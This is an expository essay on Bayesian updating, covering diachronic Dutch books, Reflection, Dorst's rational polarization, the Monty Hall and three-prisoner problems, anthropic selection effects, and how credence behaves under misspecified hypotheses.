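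2. He also sells you a ticket that pays 2/3 if the coin lands tails. You think tails has a probability of 1/4, so you pay 1/6. You have now spent 2/3.
3. If the coin lands tails, the first ticket is worthless and the second pays 2/3, so you break even.
4. If it lands heads, the second ticket is worthless. Your credence in "two-headed" is still 1/2, so you sell the first ticket back to him for 1/2. You have lost 1/6.

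You can lose money but can't win any. The bookie can make the loss certain by adding a side bet that pays you 1/24 if the coin lands heads and costs you 1/8 if it lands tails. You consider this fair, because heads is three times as probable as tails and the possible loss is three times the possible gain. With the side bet, you lose 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8 after heads and 1/8 after tails. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general formula, in which the sure loss is the probability of the observation times the gap between your new credence and the one Bayes' rule gives. Here that is 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8.

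If you overreact instead, the bookie reverses the trades. Suppose you square the likelihoods, so your credence in "two-headed" rises to 0.8 after heads. He buys the two tickets from you for 2/3 and, after heads, sells the first one back for 0.8. You also lose money after heads if you never update or move only halfway to the Bayesian posterior, even though both rules keep your average credence in "two-headed" at 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, you would sell the ticket back for 2/3 after heads and break even whether the coin lands heads or tails.

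The bookie must be able to plan all this without knowing more than you do. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes someone with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is true. She then learns something that lowers her credence to 0.4, so she pays another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. She has spent $1.20 to receive $1, but she did nothing wrong, because the evidence might equally have raised her credence and nobody could have planned her loss. Gallow also points out that no bookie can plan against a person who has no rule and chooses new credences on impulse. The argument therefore needs the further premise that you ought to have a rule.

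### Why not just refuse to bet?

You can avoid the loss by staying away from bookies. You could even profit if a bookie made the same trades with you in the opposite direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes both points about people whose credences break the laws of probability, and concludes that the trouble with such credences can't be that they will lead to losses.

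Lewis agreed that the money isn't the point. He thought the bets reveal a contradiction, because you put two different values on the same transaction. Before the toss, you think a ticket on "two-headed" would be worth 2/3 if the coin landed heads, so you consider it a mistake to sell it for 1/2 in that case. But you also plan to consider that sale fair once the coin has landed heads, and these valuations conflict even if you never meet a bookie.

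Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objects that you would foresee the second trade. If you know that you will sell the ticket back for 1/2 after heads, you know that paying 2/3 for the pair can only lose you money, so you will turn down the first offer. Maher considers the argument fallacious because you were never willing to accept the whole set of bets. His objection shows how you can avoid the loss, but it does less to show that your updating rule is rational. You would be refusing two tickets at prices you consider fair, only because you expect to make a later trade that you already consider bad.

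Maher also criticizes an argument by the philosopher Colin Howson, who held that your present credence of 2/3 given heads commits you to the statement "if the coin lands heads, the fair price is 2/3." When you see heads, logic then seems to require you to accept that price. Maher replies that you could give up the conditional statement instead. That is logically possible, but you have learned only that the coin landed heads, which you had already allowed for when you accepted the statement.

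### The accuracy argument

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued for conditionalizing on the basis of accuracy rather than money. Before you observe anything, you can compare plans for updating by how accurate you expect each one to make you. Conditionalizing has the best expected accuracy by your present credences.

We can check this for the coin using surprisal as the measure of inaccuracy. If your credence that the coin is two-headed is 0.8, your surprisal is 0.32 bits if it is two-headed and 2.32 bits if it is fair. The last column gives the average over everything that could happen, weighted by your credences before the toss.

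| Rule | "Two-headed" after heads | "Two-headed" after tails | Loss to the bookie after heads, without the side bet | Expected surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Move halfway | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Square the likelihoods | 0.8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Penalize only refuted hypotheses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Never update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

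Bayes' rule gives the best expected score for the same reason that honest reporting does. Consider only the cases in which the coin lands heads. Before the toss, you think two thirds of the probability of heads comes from the two-headed coin, so 2/3 is the honest report in those cases. The same reasoning applies to tails and to any other observation. The argument requires only that honest reports have the best expected score, so it works for every strictly proper score, including squared error.

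In 2020, Briggs and Richard Pettigrew published an accuracy argument for Bayesian updating that doesn't depend on what you expect. They showed that if you plan to update in any other way, a different combination of present credences and plan would have greater total accuracy, whatever turns out to be true.

Both versions assess plans made in advance. If you have already seen heads and moved to 1/2, your new credences give 1/2 the best expected accuracy, so you won't see anything to correct. The argument gives you a reason to plan to conditionalize, but explaining why you should carry out the plan takes something more, such as your having no reason to change your mind.

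### What else you learned, and what you might have learned

Lewis assumed that you will learn exactly one item from a list fixed in advance, and nothing else. Two objections to this assumption bear on the update rule itself.

Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, considers a weather forecaster who publishes probabilities every morning for all the days ahead. Suppose that on Monday she gives Wednesday a 30% chance of rain if Tuesday is wet. Tuesday is wet, and on Wednesday morning she says 80%. Bayes' rule would have kept her at 30% if Tuesday's rain were all she had learned, but she has also received a night's data from weather stations around the world. She couldn't have listed every possible reading on Monday and assigned a probability to each. Vovk proves that any series of forecasts could have come from someone who conditionalized on a richer stream of information, provided that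 no forecast gives a possible outcome zero probability. A bookie who sees only the forecasts and the weather can't be sure of a profit, no matter how much the forecasts change.

So you can't prove from a record of someone's credences alone that they broke the rule. Vovk suggests a weaker test, in which an imaginary skeptic starts with a small sum and trades against the forecasts without ever going into debt. If the forecasts are sound, the chance that the skeptic ever multiplies the money twentyfold is at most 1/20, and the same limit applies to a credence growing twentyfold. A large profit is good evidence against the forecaster, but it doesn't prove that she contradicted herself.

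Gallow's objection is about evidence you might have received instead. In a simplified version of Gallow's example, an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/3. You are about to learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical, but not both. Conditionalizing on either fact raises your credence in the green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a ticket on the green sphere from you for 1/3 today and sell it back to you for 1/2 tomorrow, so in this case the person who conditionalizes is sure to lose.

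Moving to 1/2 in advance wouldn't help. Your credence would then be certain to rise to 2/3, and if you moved to 2/3 it would be certain to rise to 4/5.

One reply is that you learn both the object's color and that your informant said "green" when they might have said "spherical." Suppose your informant picks one at random whenever both are true. The probability of hearing "green" is then 1 if the object is a green cube, 1/2 if it is a green sphere and 0 if it is a blue sphere. Conditionalizing on hearing "green" leaves your credence in the green sphere at 1/3, so the bookie has nothing to exploit.

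Gallow answers that you can't always tell what your total evidence was, for instance when your perception is inexact. More generally, he concludes that if you must avoid sure losses, the right response to "green" depends on what you might have learned instead. Conditionalization as philosophers usually state it depends only on your prior credences and what you did learn, so Gallow thinks the betting argument is invalid as a defense of that rule. His objection matters little for the coin, because heads and tails exclude each other and you can see which one came up. It matters more when someone else decides what to show you.

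### Reflection

The statistician Michael Goldstein in 1983 and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984 proposed a requirement that goes beyond conditionalization. Van Fraassen called it Reflection. It requires that, on the supposition that your later credence in H will be q, your present credence in H is q. If you satisfy Reflection, your present credence equals the average of your possible later ones, however you come to have them. Reflection therefore concerns how far you trust your future credences, while conditionalization covers only how you respond to evidence.

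Skyrms derives Reflection by ruling out trades that guarantee a profit. In his first example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. You can take $3 today for an orange to be delivered tomorrow, spend $2 on two apples and keep $1. Tomorrow, even at the worst prices, one of your apples will buy the orange you owe. The profit is guaranteed because today's prices are out of proportion to every weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices.

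Now suppose the market trades two kinds of ticket. The first pays $1 if your credence in H tomorrow is q. The second pays $1 if your credence in H tomorrow is q and H is true. If your credence tomorrow is q, the first will be worth $1 to you and the second will be worth q dollars. Otherwise both will be worthless. In either case the second is worth q times as much as the first, so it must cost q times as much today, or someone could make a sure profit by trading one against the other. The second price divided by the first is your present credence in H given that your credence tomorrow will be q, so this conditional credence must equal q.

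Skyrms assumes nothing about how you get from today's credences to tomorrow's, but his argument still applies to the rule that penalizes only refuted hypotheses. Under that rule, your credence in "two-headed" will be 1/2 tomorrow if the coin lands heads, so the first ticket costs 3/4 today. The second costs 1/2, which is more than half the price of the first (3/8). Someone who sells you the second ticket and buys half of the first from you makes a profit of 1/8, the same amount you lost to Lewis's bookie.

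### Spaghetti, drugs and drink

Reflection is a bad rule to follow if you expect to forget something or to think badly. Briggs collects several examples. In one by William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you had tonight. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection seems to require you to drop to 0.1 now, even though you can see the spaghetti. In an example by David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. Knowing this shouldn't make you any more confident that you can fly.

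In Maher's example, you are sure that nobody can drive safely after ten drinks, but you also know that after ten drinks you would be sure that you could. There is a 50% chance that you will have ten drinks tonight. While you are sober, a bookie offers you a bet in which you lose $1 if you don't have the ten drinks. If you do have them, you win $2 if you can't drive safely and lose $2 if you can. By your sober credences, you expect to gain 50 cents, so you accept. If you get drunk, he offers you a second bet, which wins $1 if you can drive safely and loses $3 if you can't, and you are now happy to take it. You lose $1 whatever happens.

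The sober person in this story has no reason to think better of drunk drivers. The bookie profits because that person sets different prices when sober and when drunk, but the profit doesn't show which price is wrong. Skyrms's derivation likewise shows that today's and tomorrow's credences conflict, but not that today's are wrong.

Maher also shows that requiring Reflection would have an odd consequence. A bookie will let you call a coin toss, paying you $1 if you are right and charging you $2 if you are wrong. Your credence in heads is 1/2, so you would expect to lose 50 cents and you decline. But you could first take a free, harmless drug that would make you certain of one result or the other. If you satisfied Reflection, you would have to believe that whichever result the drug made you certain of would be correct. You would then expect to win $1, so it would be irrational not to take the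 drug.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection by comparing a credence to a promise. A person of integrity can't say "I may promise to marry you, but I might not do it," and he thought doubting your own future credences was similar. Maher replied that such doubt is more like saying you would be foolish to make the promise. You are declining to endorse the commitment now, not predicting that you will break it.

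None of these cases is a reason to respond to evidence other than by conditionalizing. The drug gives you no evidence about flying, and ten drinks give you none about your driving that you hadn't already considered. Maher does offer one case as an objection to conditionalization itself. Persi is a magician who has a 90% chance of being right about how a coin will land, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If you talk to him and then take the coin-toss bet, you expect to make 70 cents, compared with nothing if you don't. So it is rational to talk to him, even though you will end up with a credence of 1 where Bayes' rule gives 0.9. But you would be better off still if you could listen to him and stop at 0.9. The example shows that it can be sensible to accept a bad update in order to get useful information, but not that the update itself is a good one.

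### Doubting yourself without contradicting yourself

If Lewis's bets show that you must conditionalize, similar bets would seem to show that you must satisfy Reflection. Some philosophers have concluded that both arguments fail. Briggs tries to keep the first and drop the second by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe something and its opposite, but believing that some of your beliefs contradict each other is only self-doubt, and that belief may well be true.

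To tell the two apart, Briggs holds fixed the bets you actually make and asks how they would have paid in other circumstances. Suppose you stay sober in Maher's example. You made only the first bet and lost $1, but that bet would have paid $2 if you had had ten drinks and been unable to drive safely. Your credences didn't commit you to bets that lose in every possible situation, so you were only doubting yourself. In Lewis's coin example, by contrast, once you have seen how the coin landed, you have lost 1/8 in every situation compatible with what you saw.

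The test depends on treating what you learned as fixed, because the bets you hold after tails might have made money if the coin had landed heads. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, uses this against Briggs. Suppose you suspect you will forget the spaghetti, and someone will later offer you a bet on what you ate, so that your answer will reveal your credence to you. Your later credence is then part of your evidence, and if you hold it fixed, the bets against Reflection also lose in every situation that remains. By Briggs's test you are now incoherent, but it is hard to see how merely finding out your own credence could make you so. Mahtani concludes that either both betting arguments succeed or both fail.

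In correspondence, Briggs accepted the consequence that a coherent person must be certain they will conditionalize in the future. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strong. She imagines a spectator at a chess game who hears from a master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator correctly works out which player it is, but does so quickly and isn't quite sure the reasoning was good. It seems harsh to call this person incoherent.

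Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, also distinguishes the two arguments by what the bookie must know. To exploit a violation of Reflection, the bookie must know your later credence without any possibility of error. If he wrongly thinks you are still sober, he won't offer you the second bet, and you may keep the $2. Lewis's bookie needs to know only how the coin landed and what your rule is. Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds.

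The accuracy argument distinguishes the cases without appealing to bets. Your present credences give the highest expected accuracy to conditionalizing, and also to ignoring what you will think after ten drinks. The standard that supports conditionalizing therefore counts against Reflection whenever you expect not to conditionalize.

Briggs proves that you should satisfy Reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that what you learn will be true, given some idealizing assumptions such as perfect knowledge of your own credences. If you aren't certain, you should subtract from your later credence the amount by which you expect it to be too high. For example, your present credence in heads, on the supposition that Persi will make you certain of heads, should be 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. If you expect to overestimate and underestimate by equal amounts, you subtract nothing.

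One supposed counterexample therefore fails. In a case that Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. If she expects the evidence against her hypothesis to be sound and expects to respond to it properly, she should be no more confident today, before it arrives, than she expects to be, on average, in three months.

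### Can you predict your own politics?

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that you can expect your credence to move even if you are confident that you will respond rationally. He begins with people who move to a place with a strong political majority. They can often foresee that their opinions will drift toward their neighbors', and most of us would attribute this drift to a failure of reasoning.

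*Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives a numerical example. Nathan has a credence of 1/2 that abortion is wrong and 1/2 that guns increase safety, and he treats the two questions as independent. His credence that the claims are either both true or both false is therefore also 1/2. He is about to immerse himself in politics, and he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become a Republican who is at least 70% confident that both claims are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become a Democrat who is at least 70% confident that both are false. He therefore expects his credence that the claims are both true or both false to rise from 50% to at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, on average, even though he doesn't know which party he will join.

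Dorst argues that such a drift could be rational because some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that you can't be sure how you ought to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. Someone has tossed a fair coin and given her a solvable string if it landed heads and an unsolvable one if tails. If there is a word, she has a 50% chance of finding it.

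She has a 1/4 chance of finding a word, which would make her certain that there is one. If she doesn't find one, her credence falls to 1/3 by Bayes' rule. Her expected credence is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as her credence before she looks.

Dorst thinks this leaves something out, because a solvable string may look like a word even to someone who can't find the solution. He thinks Haley should respond to that, though she can't be certain she is seeing it. In his model, when she fails to find a word, her rational credence that there is one is 2/3 if there is and 1/3 if there isn't.

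| | Probability | Bayes' rule with "found" or "not found" | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Word, and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The credences in Dorst's model are never further from the truth than the Bayesian ones, and are closer when Haley misses a word. She should therefore prefer them, even though she expects her credence to rise from 0.50 to 0.58. Dorst proves that this can happen only when there is ambiguity, meaning that you can't always be certain what the rational credences are. Without ambiguity, the updates you expect to improve your accuracy and decisions are exactly those that satisfy Reflection. He suggests that political arguments often work like the puzzle, because a flaw is obvious once you find it, but if you find none you can't be sure whether you overlooked one.

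*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of ambiguous evidence. It argues that if a string "looks like a word" exactly when there is a word, and Haley can't tell whether it does, then she hasn't observed anything. A hunch, however, is an observation, and she can give it a likelihood like any other. Suppose that she gets a hunch two thirds of the time when she misses a word and one third of the time when there is no word. Bayes' rule then takes her credence that there is a word to 1/2 after a hunch and to 1/5 if she finds no word and has no hunch. Including the cases in which she finds a word, her average credence is again 1/2.

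A commenter on the reply proposes a way to profit from Haley, assuming her future credence in heads averages 0.52. He would buy a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents today, along with a contract to receive a $1 ticket on tails after the search. If she expects to value the tails ticket at 48 cents by then, he says, she should sell him the contract for 48 cents, and he will have paid 98 cents for a certain dollar. But Haley can refuse, because the contract pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She gives that a probability of 1/2 today, so the contract is worth 50 cents to her now, whatever she expects to think later.

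Skyrms's derivation doesn't show that Haley is irrational either, because it uses tickets that pay out according to tomorrow's credence. In Dorst's model, the rational credence is 1/3 only when there is no word, so if Haley could find out that it was 1/3, she would know the answer to the puzzle. Her credence can be expected to drift only if she can't tell what she ought to believe. She may know that she wrote down 1/3, but she must doubt whether 1/3 was the right response.

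The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as rational. The reply's author accepts that nobody can keep consistent credences about everything they might observe, and so expects real people's credences to drift, but considers this less than fully rational. Dorst calls an update rational if you would choose it over keeping your current credences, given that you can't be sure how to read your evidence. Dorst has the better case about a single puzzle, because Haley can't use a hunch she can't identify.

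A long series of puzzles poses a harder problem for Dorst. If Haley's credences average 0.58 over a thousand strings and she treats the strings as independent, she will end up almost certain that more than half of them have solutions. Dorst accepts this result and uses it to model how sensible people can end up at political extremes. But a fair coin chose the strings, so the chance that more than half have solutions is only about 50%. Haley knew this before she started, so she could work out that her credences were too high on average, even if she couldn't tell which ones to lower.

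## How can a correctly computed update still mislead?

Haley's credence drifts upward because she can't be sure how to read her evidence. Even when the evidence is clear, your credence can drift upward if you put the wrong event into Bayes' rule. The standard example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and then lets you switch. This time he opens door 3. How probable is it now that the car is behind door 1?

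When the host opens door 3, many people update only on the fact that the car is not behind it. That fact has a probability of 1 if the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the probability of each rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and they conclude that there is no reason to switch. The arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning would also have raised the probability of door 1 to 1/2 if the host had opened door 2. So before he opened either door, you could have been certain that your credence in door 1 would rise to 1/2. The average of your possible later credences would then be 1/2, but it has to equal your initial credence of 1/3.

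You observed that the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and we assume he chooses between them at random.

| Car behind | Prior | Probability that he opens door 3 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Monty Hall problem, you pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show that it isn't there. Door 1 stays at 1/3, so switching to door 2 doubles your chance of winning. The host's choice favors door 2 because he had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. "The car is not behind door 3" follows from what you saw, but it omits how the host chose the door. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) describes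 the mistake as ignoring the difference between observing an event and the event's having occurred. The likelihood in Bayes' rule must be the probability of the whole observation, including how you came to make it.

Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is. He opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and it is door 3, which reveals a goat. The probability of this is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and 1/2 if it is behind door 2, so this time your credence in your own door rises to 1/2. The balance still holds, because there was a 1/3 chance that he would reveal the car, which would have dropped your credence to zero. You see the same goat behind the same door in both versions, but the right answer depends on what the host would have done if the car had been elsewhere.

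### Hosts and jailers with habits

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss an older puzzle with the same structure. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, are to be executed, and A doesn't know which. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If A updates only on "B will be executed," his estimate of his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It would also fall to 1/2 if the jailer named C, so A could apparently lower his estimate just by asking.

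Suppose A knows that the jailer dislikes naming C and never does so if he can help it. If the jailer names C anyway, he must have had no choice, so B is the one who will live and A will certainly die. If the jailer names B, A's chance of survival really does rise to 1/2. More generally, let r be the probability that the jailer names B when he could name either. Then

probability that A survives, after the jailer names B = r / (1 + r).

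A's posterior is 1/3 when r is 1/2, and it ranges from 0 to 1/2 as r varies. For every value of r, A's two possible posteriors still average to 1/3.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) points out that when the car is equally likely to be behind any door, just deleting the opened door from the possibilities gives the wrong answer for at least one of the doors the host might open. The jailer who dislikes naming C is the best case for this shortcut, which is right when he names B and badly wrong when he names C. If you don't know the host's habits, the paper suggests treating the problem as a game in which he chooses how to report and you choose how to update, with the aim of minimizing your worst-case expected loss. In the Monty Hall problem, this gives the usual answer of 1/3 for your own door and 2/3 for the other closed one. If surprisal is the measure of loss, your expected loss is then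 0.92 bits whatever his habits are, and no other policy can guarantee less.

### When can you ignore how you found out?

Deleting the excluded possibilities and rescaling gives the right answer if what you were told was equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The forgetful host satisfies it, but the informed host doesn't, because he opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind your door and 1 if it is behind the other closed door. The condition holds automatically when the possible observations can't overlap, as with heads and tails or the wet and dry pavement. It can fail when more than one true report is available and somebody chooses between them, as in Gallow's example of the green sphere. Grünwald and Halpern show that in such settings the condition often can't be met.

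The obvious remedy is to list everything you might have been told, with its probability under each hypothesis, but you may not be able to. In a problem by van Fraassen, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost in an area that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half is divided equally between a headquarters company and a second company. Headquarters radios her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's part. Judy had never thought about what messages she might get, so she has no likelihoods for this one.

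Under one popular rule for such cases, Judy adopts the credences that fit the message and differ least from her old ones, as measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence in Blue territory from 0.50 to 0.53, although the message seems to give no information about whether she is in Blue or Red. Grünwald and Halpern note that the rule raises her credence in Blue whatever odds headquarters gives, unless they are even. Judy could therefore predict the rise before turning on the radio, which is the same fault as in the Monty Hall problem. Grünwald and Halpern favor an analysis that models what headquarters might have said, which leaves her credence in Blue at 0.50.

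Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, proposes changing the update rule instead. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin behind a curtain, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If you learn this because you read on a sign only that they didn't both land tails, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If you see one coin land heads through a gap in the curtain but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2. You learn the same proposition in both cases, but Yablo argues that how it came to be true can matter. Under his rule, active conditioning, a learning experience can also change how probable you think it is that Al's coin, Betty's coin or both made the proposition true.

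The natural objection is that you learned more in the second case, namely that the coin on the left landed heads, and ordinary conditionalization on that gives 1/2. Yablo finds nothing definitively wrong with this reply, but he complains that you can almost always invent richer evidence afterward that makes Bayes' rule give the answer you want, which is little help when you are deciding what to believe. That complaint seems fair for someone in Judy's position. For the coins, though, you can easily state the richer evidence in advance, and ordinary conditionalization works.

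### Eddington's net

Selective observation is the same problem with an instrument in the place of the host. Arthur Eddington, who organized the eclipse expeditions, imagined someone who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Suppose he has caught 20 fish, all longer than that, and is comparing the hypothesis that all the fish in the area are that long with the hypothesis that only half are. If his net could catch fish of any size, the catch would have a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and about one in a million under the second, giving 20 bits of evidence for the first. With the coarse net, every fish he catches will be longer than two inches under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, and he has learned nothing from their lengths. (He may have learned something from how long it took to catch 20.)

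### Does surviving count as evidence?

It's less clear what to conclude when you might not have been there to observe anything. In a well-known example by the philosopher John Leslie, a firing squad of expert marksmen all fire at you, yet you survive. You might conclude that they meant to miss. Suppose there are ten of them, each with a 10% chance of missing by accident, and that beforehand you thought there was one chance in a thousand that they had agreed to spare you. The probability of ten accidental misses is one in 10 billion, so the odds that they meant to miss are now about 10 million to 1.

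Some philosophers object that your survival works like Eddington's net. Given that you are observing anything, you were certain to find yourself alive, whether or not the marksmen meant to miss. Both likelihoods are then 1, so your survival is no evidence about their intentions.

By the product rule, the probability that you survive and notice it is the probability that you survive times the probability that you notice it given that you survived. The second factor is 1 under both hypotheses, as the objection says. The first is 1 if the shooters meant to miss and one in 10 billion if they didn't. You may treat your survival as background knowledge, but then your prior must already take it into account, just as your likelihood for the wet pavement had to change once you had seen the dry car roof. The objection leaves out the first factor because it combines a prior from before the shots with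 a likelihood from after them. Eddington's fisherman leaves out no such factor, because he was going to end up with a net full of large fish under either hypothesis.

A bystander who saw all ten marksmen miss would also conclude that they had meant to, and it would be odd if you had to disagree with her when you both knew the same facts. So in this case your survival is evidence that they meant to miss.

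The dispute is harder to settle when nobody could have held a prior before the observation. The premise of a fine-tuning argument is that life could exist only if certain physical constants fell within narrow ranges, and the conclusion is that something other than chance explains why they do. The philosopher Elliott Sober and others have objected that we could only have observed constants that permit life. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* argues that this and four other objections fail. But unlike the prisoner, who had credences before the shots that he could update, nobody had credences about the constants before there was life. Anyone who counts our existence as evidence has to say what prior would have been reasonable without it.

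The same question affects estimates of risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas quotes Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's argument about disasters that would sterilize a planet. If observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, they will always find that their planet has survived that long, even if such disasters typically strike every thousand years. Earth's long survival would then be no evidence of how common they are. Thomas replies that surviving so long is evidence that the rate is low, and that this cancels the selection effect.

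To see the cancellation, suppose the chance of an asteroid strike in each era is either 80% or 20%, and every strike has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| What happens in one era | Probability if the rate is 80% | Probability if the rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Strike, with survivors | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Strike, no survivors | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Survivors who use the whole observation should count a quiet era as 4 to 1 evidence for the lower rate and a strike as 4 to 1 evidence for the higher one. They would use the same ratios if strikes never killed anybody. If they instead take their survival for granted, they divide the first column by 0.6 and the second by 0.9, which shifts the evidence from every era toward the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. That shift is justified only if they have also lowered their prior for the higher rate to account for their survival, in which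 case the two adjustments cancel.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

You can use the martingale property to catch the Monty Hall mistake before the host opens a door, but it doesn't help when you score the right event and the true hypothesis is missing from your list. Suppose you are sure that a coin lands heads either 80% or 90% of the time, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/2. You toss it 100 times and get 50 heads.

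| Surprisal in bits | 80% heads | 90% heads |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| One tail | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| Fifty heads and fifty tails | 132.2 | 173.7 |
| Expected total for 100 tosses if the hypothesis is true | 72.2 | 46.9 |

The tosses favor the 80% hypothesis by 41.5 bits, or about 3 trillion to 1. You are now practically certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, although it has behaved exactly like a fair one. You would offer 4 to 1 on heads for the next toss, and more tosses of the same kind would make you more certain.

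The posterior doesn't show that both hypotheses predicted the tosses poorly, because Bayes' rule keeps only the difference between their surprisals. If both totals had been 60 bits lower, an ordinary result for the 80% hypothesis, you would have ended up with the same credences. The sign of trouble was in P(E), the overall probability of what you saw. Your own surprisal, calculated from P(E), was 133 bits, when before the tosses you would have expected about 60. Dividing by P(E) to make your credences add up to 1 removed that information.

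### Checking predictions without a rival

A simple predictive check recovers the warning by comparing a hypothesis's surprisal with the amount expected if it were true. Under the 80% hypothesis, each head short of 80 adds 2 bits to the total. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 4, so the total should usually be within about 8 bits of the expected 72. The actual total of 132 is seven and a half standard deviations too high. If the hypothesis were true, the chance of 50 heads or fewer would be about one in 47 billion.

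Arbital's *Strictly confused* calls a hypothesis "strictly confused" when it predicts the data much worse than it should if it were true. Its example is a coin that supposedly lands on one side 90% of the time but produces a random-looking sequence. You can tell that something is wrong with the hypothesis without having thought of a fair coin, so you know to look for an alternative before you have one in mind.

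Total surprisal won't always reveal the problem. Every sequence of 100 tosses has a surprisal of 100 bits under the fair-coin hypothesis, so no sequence can be more surprising than expected. If the coin keeps producing two tails followed by two heads, you have to check something else, such as how often a toss matches the one two places before it. In this pattern it never does, while with a fair coin it would about half the time. But if you check enough features, one of them will look odd by chance. In one of Arbital's examples, somebody objects to a fair coin because its first nine tosses consist of a palindrome of four followed by a palindrome of five, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

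A commenter on the page calls the check "extra-Bayesian" because it considers data you might have seen but didn't. Its result can therefore depend on when you planned to stop collecting data. Suppose you toss a coin six times and only the last toss is tails. If you had planned to stop at the first tail, the chance that a fair coin would take at least six tosses is 1/32. If you had planned on six tosses, the chance of at most one tail is 7/64. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the first plan but not under the second. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior either way, because each hypothesis gives the sequence the same probability under both plans.

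A failed check is better treated as a reason to look for new hypotheses than as a refutation. In Good's urn of 100 balls, a significance test would have rejected the hypothesis that 50 were black, but the list of alternatives was complete and all of them predicted the observation worse.

You can also check your forecasts as the data come in by tracking the winnings of the skeptic Vovk describes, who bets against them without ever going into debt. Suppose the skeptic bets as though every chance of heads from 0 to 1 were equally plausible. After 50 heads and 50 tails, each dollar the skeptic started with has become about $1.2 billion. If your forecasts had been sound, the chance of the skeptic ever doing that well would have been at most one in 1.2 billion. *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2026) applies sequential tests to Context Tree Weighting,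 a method that predicts a sequence by averaging over many models of how each symbol depends on the ones before it.

### Where does the credence go?

Even when every hypothesis on the list is false, credence usually concentrates on some of them. If the coin is fair, the 80% hypothesis has an average surprisal of 1.32 bits per toss and the 90% hypothesis has 1.74, while the true hypothesis would have 1. The excess, here 0.32 and 0.74 bits, is each hypothesis's divergence from the truth. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, with independent observations, credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

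Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends this to observations that depend on one another, under some technical conditions. In one example, the data are a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken run of 1s has an even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next digit from a fixed number of earlier digits, its memory. None of the hypotheses is true, because a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed memory, but a longer memory allows a better approximation. Every fixed length of memory therefore eventually loses its credence to longer ones. Shalizi compares this to natural selection, which favors the fittest organisms present even if none is very fit, with hypotheses as the organisms and likelihood as fitness.

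The hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth may not be the numerically closest one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and your only hypotheses are 60% and 100%. The 100% hypothesis is closer, but the first tail rules it out and leaves you certain of 60%.

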